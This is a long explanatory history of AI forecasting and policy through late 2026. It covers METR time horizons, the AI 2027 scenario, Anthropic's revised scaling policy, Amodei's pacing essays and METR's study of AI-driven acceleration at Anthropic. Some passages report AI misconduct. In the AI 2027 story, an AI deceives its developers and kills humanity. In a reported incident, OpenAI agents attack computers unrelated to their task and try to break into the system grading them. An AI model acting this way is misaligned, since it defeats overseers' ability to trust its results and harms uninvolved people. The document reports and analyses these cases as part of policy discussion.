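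The most serious challenge comes from data on AI's work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google released in autumn 2026 about their own staff's work. AI succeeded 80% of the time on jobs of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend gave a job length 33 times OpenAI's. Part of the gap must come from experienced staff working faster than newcomers, but METR's largest estimate of that difference was 18 times.

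A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if AI improved at real work as fast as it does on METR's tasks. Naam argues that it doesn't, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. Five months is too short to settle whether Naam is right. If the slower growth persists, forecasts based on METR's chart could be wrong by many years.

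METR has been trying to close this gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers often design tests and choose promising experiments, and both take judgment.

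The measurement has become part of the race. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic competing to outdo each other's time horizons, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips, partly in the hope of keeping the trend line rising. Nguyen and Fithian mention that people have also used the chart to argue for a slowdown, among them Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

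### A scenario built around a race

On April 3, 2025, two weeks after METR first announced its results, five writers published *AI 2027*, a story about where such trends might lead (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that learns to do AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted $100 million training runs, controls on chip exports and models that reason step by step.

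The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It drew on extrapolated trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story relied on a forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers, which was based partly on how quickly time horizons were growing.

The 2027 in the title is the year the team thought most likely, but its members' medians were somewhat later. For example, suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 5% before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years or never. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2029. The team added an explanation to the website in November 2025 because so many readers had taken 2027 as a firm prediction.

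Competition drives the plot. OpenBrain's rivals begin three to nine months behind. China then steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by autumn 2027 a Chinese laboratory is only about two months behind. That autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest AI is deceiving them. The officials and executives in charge must decide whether to stop using it, knowing that they could lose the lead if they delay even briefly.

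In one ending they carry on, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other they slow down, build a more trustworthy system with help from outside researchers, and stay ahead by combining the computing power of American companies. The team wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from much the same situation. It said it was trying to predict events and wasn't recommending either course.

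The disaster happens without any character being reckless. Given a two-month lead and a rival who won't stop, each decision looks defensible. But the team that wrote the story chose the size of that lead and the timing of the theft, so the story can't show that real companies will face the same choice.

Critics have mostly attacked the forecast of when AI would take over programming. It gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of time horizons would take less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take 4 / 0.1, or 40 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length in 40 months, whether today's AI can handle tasks of one minute or one day. The forecast then depends almost entirely on the assumed 10%, which nobody has measured.

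There is a reasonable argument for some speeding up. A person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a two-year one, because both need much the same skills, so an AI with those skills might go quickly from tasks of months to tasks of any length. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt accepted this argument but expected the effect to matter mainly once AI could reliably do month-long tasks. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that it would make doublings twice as fast before then, and put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%.

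Early results fell below the steepest curve. A reader in a LessWrong discussion started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the curve implied an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August. Mythos Preview was still below 4 hours in May 2026.

Another objection is that AI may succeed at test tasks well before it can do a whole job. Greenblatt thought it would probably take about two more years to get from AI that completes month-long test tasks 80% of the time to AI that can do all research engineering. Automating the rest of AI research might then take another three to eighteen months. In August 2025 he therefore lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He nearly doubled it in early 2026.

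### Later, earlier, and earlier again

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another member of the team, kept revising their forecasts at the AI Futures Project. They switched to forecasting the arrival of what they call the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
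|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December dates came from a new forecasting model. They were later than the ones behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By April, METR had published its faster trend, and new AI models had kept pace with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

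Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, so at his new pace this judgment alone would bring the date forward by about six months. The forecast therefore depends in good part on his impressions of a single model, even though it looks like a calculation.

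The group admitted in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* that its method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the group added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

The programmer method can be done by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

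The result depends heavily on the current speed-up, which is surprisingly hard to measure:

| Current speed-up | Basis | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that could require them to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But if the gain keeps doubling every five months, the entire range from a barely noticeable benefit to a fourfold one moves the date by only about two and a half years.

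All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had set the inputs for each method. There is also a lot of uncertainty around the medians. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast reached a 10% chance by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's reached the same levels by June 2027 and October 2070.

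Other forecasters moved in the same directions at the same times. FutureSearch found that most of the people it tracks moved their dates later or left them unchanged during 2025, and that everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the swings closely followed each season's new models, and that many forecasts shortened again in November after METR studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic.

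A METR researcher had a similar experience over a shorter period. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes the researcher's predictions from January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, those predictions already looked much too conservative.

### What the expert panel expected

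The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to ask the same people about AI every month or so. It recruited 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists and 60 superforecasters. The panel is much broader than the AI Futures Project, and most of its members don't forecast AGI for a living.

Its median AGI forecasts from April and May 2026 were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates apply only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance of that at 80%.

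Asking people to predict what a panel will think can cause confusion. In an earlier survey, the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. Someone who answered 23% could think the scenario itself very unlikely or quite likely. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

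The same survey in spring 2026 asked about METR's measurements, so some of the answers can already be checked. When it opened on April 20, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR announced a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so most of the increase they expected for the year had come in under three weeks.

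The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for members of the public. Oddly, the experts' answers imply that growth will slow sharply after 2026. Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of that year means doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend, but they expected the next 1.2 doublings, to eight hours, to take another three or four years.

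On either the four-month or the seven-month trend, models would reach eight hours less than a year after Mythos Preview's result. The experts' forecast for 2030 therefore implied a sharp slowdown, but METR's data showed no sign of one. The experts may have expected progress to stall, doubted that METR could measure such long tasks, or answered each question separately without comparing the results.

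The panel has raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How well people forecast 2025

A year is long enough to check some predictions. The survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025 included these questions, with results from Epoch AI:

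| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software faults fixed | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
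| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were not skeptics about AI, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. The starting revenue figure was a few months out of date, but that explains only part of the error. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. But they overestimated how much public worry about AI would grow.

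Their predictions were best where they had a trend to extend, which gives some support to using METR's data to forecast a year or two ahead. Revenue partly tests the hype critique, because customers pay for what a product does today. Its rapid growth suggests that the companies were selling useful products as well as a promise, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

### Why the dates remain two decades apart

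Kokotajlo's date of November 2027 is for coding and assumes that nobody slows development, while the panel's date of 2050 is for every desk job. Judging by Greenblatt's forecasts, the panel's wider milestone explains only a few years of the gap between the two dates.

The larger disagreement is about whether success on tests will carry over to ordinary work. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Both can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because Erdil doubts that high scores are strong evidence that AGI is close. This also explains how people with long and short timelines could be about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. Naam's data from inside the companies support Erdil's side, and revenue growth supports Lifland's.

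Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. If it does, the current trend has to continue for only a few more years before progress accelerates, and most of the remaining work could follow quickly. If experiments, computing power or human judgment hold research back, the work that AI does worst could take decades to automate. A late date such as 2050 makes sense only if most of that acceleration never happens or has little effect outside computing.

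The forecasts differ less in their ranges than in their medians. The panel's median expert, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, and Lifland gives a 10% chance that even the Automated Coder won't arrive until after October 2070. A government that takes either forecast seriously has to plan for both early and late arrival.

Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, so more data may not lead them to agree. They suggest deciding in advance which events should change a plan. For example, they think people should reconsider the assumptions behind long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. By Greenblatt's account, AI agents were already doing this in early 2026, at least when checking the result took little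 effort.

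## From "we cannot stop alone" to "we must slow down", January to September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published three long essays on AI policy between January and September 2026. In all three he expected extremely powerful AI within a few years. Early in the year he suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, but by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down.

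In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned that "powerful AI", which he likened to a huge team of geniuses, was close. He wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without help (reproduced in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*). He feared that dictators would use powerful AI to make their rule total, so he wanted strict export controls on the hardware. In February, just after Anthropic withdrew a promise to slow down on its own, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that a single company could not slow down without regulators.

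### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were. Higher levels required stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it had the matching safeguards.

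Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute quadrupled, and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to trigger an alarm while the model still had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If the alarm went off before the safeguards were ready, training would stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

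In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a much wider exception, in a footnote. If any other leading developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then be adding only a little to the total risk. It would also have to admit how high that total was and press the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the general promise with narrower ones that depend on competitors:

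| Situation | 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until safeguards are ready | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until safeguards are ready | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
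| A close rival goes ahead without safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |

The bottom row describes the race that people worry about most, and there the promise has gone.

The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one. A forecast of when AI research will be automated is therefore also a forecast of when these promises will start to apply. Anthropic has had trouble defining the threshold. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model also counts if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. But AI that merely makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress does not cross the threshold.

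### How much competitors explain

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial hadn't settled whether the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The second reason was that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security against theft was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

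None of these is directly about a competitor. But if Anthropic had no competitors and couldn't build a safeguard, it could stop training, as it had promised in 2023. It rejected that option because of its rivals, arguing that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. So Anthropic expected the promise to become hard to keep because of the technical difficulties, but gave it up because of competition.

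Anthropic was acting on a prediction about its rivals, since it wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar rules within months, which is some evidence against that prediction. If one company's restraint can encourage rivals to follow, withdrawing it may encourage them to loosen their own rules.

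*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, though the group's first reaction was "rather negative". The blogger Zvi gave Anthropic some credit for honesty, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly withdrawing a commitment is better than quietly breaking it later. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, though outsiders cannot tell whether it has considered this. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification.

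### June: tests without a slowdown

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei wrote that another year or two of progress on the existing trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought Claude Mythos Preview had made the dangers undeniable by showing how much damage AI could do to computer security. He argued that publishing safety information was no longer enough and that governments should regulate AI more like aircraft.

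Under Amodei's proposal, outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. Blocking a release would not necessarily slow development, because the company could still use the model to build the next one. Amodei expected that tougher measures might be needed "perhaps relatively soon", if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes, but he didn't want to call for them before the evidence supported them.

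Amodei took a hard line on China. He wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the group's standards, and the group would "contain and outcompete" regimes that stayed repressive. Anthropic likewise argued in a 2026 paper on AI leadership that democracies had to lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but the American lead is closer to six months, so the comparison is a poor guide to who would win today.

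At the end of July, more than 1,300 people working at the leading US AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. Pacing means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and that Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

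### What had changed by September

Amodei published his third essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on the weekend of September 12. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026), and gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In January he had expected AI to build its successors alone in a year or two, and now he thought recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry.

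The other was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the agents tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He gave no probability, but the period ends in September 2027, when people will be able to check whether it happened.

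He had also changed his mind about how useful extra time would be. He thought research during a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He called the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and so thought another year or two before AI became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

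In his essay, he kept most of the beliefs behind the race argument. He still thought that powerful AI was near, that whoever led in AI would gain enormous power, and that democracies would use it better than the Chinese Communist Party. But he now proposed that his American rivals agree to slow down with him, while he continued to plan for a China that would not. A shorter forecast had made him more willing to slow down, which is the opposite of what the race argument implies.

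### Evaluators, companies, then governments

Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

The first step is for every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of its competitors.

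This step addresses the problem Hinton raised in 2023, that nobody could verify whether a rival had stopped. It may also avoid a danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where teams that know each other's exact capabilities can take greater risks. An evaluator can confirm that a company is keeping to an agreement without telling its rivals how advanced its latest AI model is. But this requires a trusted evaluator. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed METR's near-monopoly on that trust, and METR has only about thirty people.

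The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may improve without checks. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break competition law, so the companies would need the government's permission. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because AI is moving faster than legislation. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, objected on *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to pace it, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

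The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modeled on SALT, the 1970s US-Soviet talks that limited missiles. The columnist points out that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast an AI is improving itself. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from far away. Evaluators inside the laboratories could see what satellites can't, but China and the United States would each have to let them in.

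### How much time the American lead can buy

Amodei wrote that until China agrees to slow down, pacing will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates this lead at about six and a half months, based on scores on dozens of tests.

Suppose Chinese companies keep advancing at the speed the Americans used to. The American lead then lasts six and a half months if the Americans stop completely, 13 months if they continue at half speed, and 26 months at three-quarters speed. But in every case, they can delay reaching any given level of ability by at most six and a half months without China getting there first.

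Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". On these numbers, the lead provides about six months. The rest would have to come from a bigger lead, an agreement with China, or a Chinese slowdown prompted by the American one.

That last possibility is more realistic than it sounds, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones. They train on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, and they copy techniques that the Americans have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. If American companies held each model back from the public for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. (This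 would allow more time for testing, but it isn't pacing, since the companies would keep developing more powerful models in private.)

A limit on computing power would shrink the United States' lead over China. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year on the trend that Aschenbrenner extended. At that rate, halving the computing power used for training would set a company back by roughly 3.6 months, and cutting it by three quarters would set it back by roughly 7.2 months, slightly more than the present lead. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, so it could halve its computing power for training and still have far more than China. ChinaTalk also concludes that such limits would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

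These estimates weaken the objection that any slowdown would give China the lead in AI. They don't account for the possible theft of the most advanced American models, which could erase the American lead overnight.

Treating the lead as a budget also poses a political problem. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favored suggested that a larger lead was always better. Amodei himself wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace. Someone who always wants a larger lead will never agree to use any of it to slow down. A government could guard against this by setting the figure beforehand, for example by promising to slow down whenever independent tests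 put the lead above six months.

### What the other company heads agreed to

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei within two days, but they promised much less than he had asked for:

| Who | Response | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
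| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Expressed support | None |

None of them promised to train models more slowly. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse, but it wouldn't stop a company from using its best model to build a better one. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

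In July, Hassabis proposed a regulator run jointly by government and industry, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and thought other countries would join if the United States went first, according to Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe*.

A company can easily say that everyone should slow down, because saying so doesn't require it to act until the others slow down. The 2023 statement on extinction committed its signatories to just as little. Altman's promise on evaluators is a stronger commitment, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has let the evaluators in and what they were allowed to see. If both OpenAI and Anthropic keep that promise, each will have better evidence about the other than any two AI companies have had before.

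### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said during a visit to Ireland. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

Trump and Bessent both assumed that the winner takes everything. If that's true, almost any risk is worth running to avoid second place, and it hardly matters whether AGI is two years away or ten. Neither man explained in these remarks how the winner would keep its lead when its nearest rival is only about half a year behind. Bessent's claim is also hard to reconcile with the H200 chip sales to China that the government had allowed nine months earlier.

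David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was more measured. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts". His conclusion follows if recursive self-improvement is about to turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one. But progress that fast would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued.

China objected that the plan was aimed at China. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. There is a lot of truth in this, because Amodei had called for tighter restrictions on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation in the same essay in which he hoped for China's cooperation.

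The columnist in The New Indian Express thinks this tension is the plan's main flaw, and draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four inputs: the gap between two players, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Depending on these inputs, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the one behind sprints to overtake it. The columnist places Amodei's plan in the last situation. In the model, that situation ends if the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't help. Yet Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

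Chip controls can still help in another way, by making a slowdown safer even if a rival never cooperates. In the invented example at the start of this history, pausing alone was better than hurrying as long as the developer kept at least a 46% chance of finishing first, and restricting a rival's chips raises that chance. But the restrictions also make China less likely to trust the people proposing an agreement. The United States would give up little by sharing evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and doing so might persuade Chinese officials that they have as much to lose as anyone.

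European countries have less AI development to slow down, and some of their concerns are different. The Economist, in the article republished by the Hindustan Times, warned that America and China might restrict other countries' access to their best models for economic or strategic reasons. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, asked what would happen to a country that America cut off: "Are your factories going to still run?" Such a country might welcome AI safety rules but object to the American government writing them.

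### Doubts about motives, and calls to stop

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay, and the New Indian Express column expected the listing to value the company at over $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was also winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf agrees that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

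A leading company can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, which is one answer to Trump's question about why executives would ask for it. But the leader is also the company in the best position to be careful, so an honest leader and a cynical one might propose the same plan. Their motives would become clearer when a rule put them at a disadvantage. Amodei's plan at least gives outside evaluators a role in checking Anthropic, and he wanted governments to make them compulsory. Karpf's objection applies mainly to the voluntary agreements Amodei wanted in the meantime.

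Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Alberto notes that some readers wanted to stop the technology entirely, as the Future of Life Institute had proposed for superintelligence in 2025. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to show by example that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to adopt them. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes competitors to do the same, and that the standards at the "top" are still far too low. Even Amodei accepts that a company can set such an example while in second place.

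Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, argued that careful developers can make the risk very small, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a year or two of extra safety work could be enough, and a permanent stop would deprive people of the cures and economic growth he expects from AI. If researchers still can't make superintelligence safe after that time, pacing will only have postponed the decision to stop until AI systems are more powerful.

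## Measured acceleration, forecasts for 2027 and the first delays, November and December 2026

When Amodei wrote in September that AI was speeding up its own development, outsiders mostly could not check the claim. METR, which measures time horizons, was already inside Anthropic trying to find out how large the effect was. It published its findings on November 5, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had moved their dates earlier, some into 2027.

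### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They had test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained them, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

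They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. According to Naam, as a rule of thumb, a five-point gain on Epoch's index corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on everything they had seen, most of the researchers thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They credited AI with roughly 80% of the current speed-up. They were confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in training computation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

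The 80% matters more to forecasters than the doubling. If Anthropic had sped up by hiring more researchers, its pace would stop rising when the hiring stopped. If AI is responsible, each better model can speed up work on the next, which is how recursive self-improvement is supposed to begin. However, METR called its 80% figure very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet do much research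 by itself.

METR listed several reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other tasks. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look faster by comparison. If a normal pace for those years was 25% faster than Anthropic's, for example, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. That could be consistent with METR's finding on training computation if the extra money went on staff, data and smaller experiments, but AI would then account for less of the acceleration.

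Other evidence shows that progress can speed up without AI doing the research. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique like that can raise the pace for a while without making the next improvement easier to find.

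OpenAI's figures are a more direct challenge. In November it published its own study of how AI affects its research, with more data than METR had been able to publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the study found only a small increase in the pace of progress, on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's models are about as good as Anthropic's, and many of its staff were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If AI assistance could double a laboratory's pace, OpenAI should have seen something closer to a doubling too. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, but one would also expect this difference if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up.

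METR's estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and AI was taking over more research tasks. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its researchers had changed their minds about these bottlenecks several times during the study.

### Evidence that rivals could use

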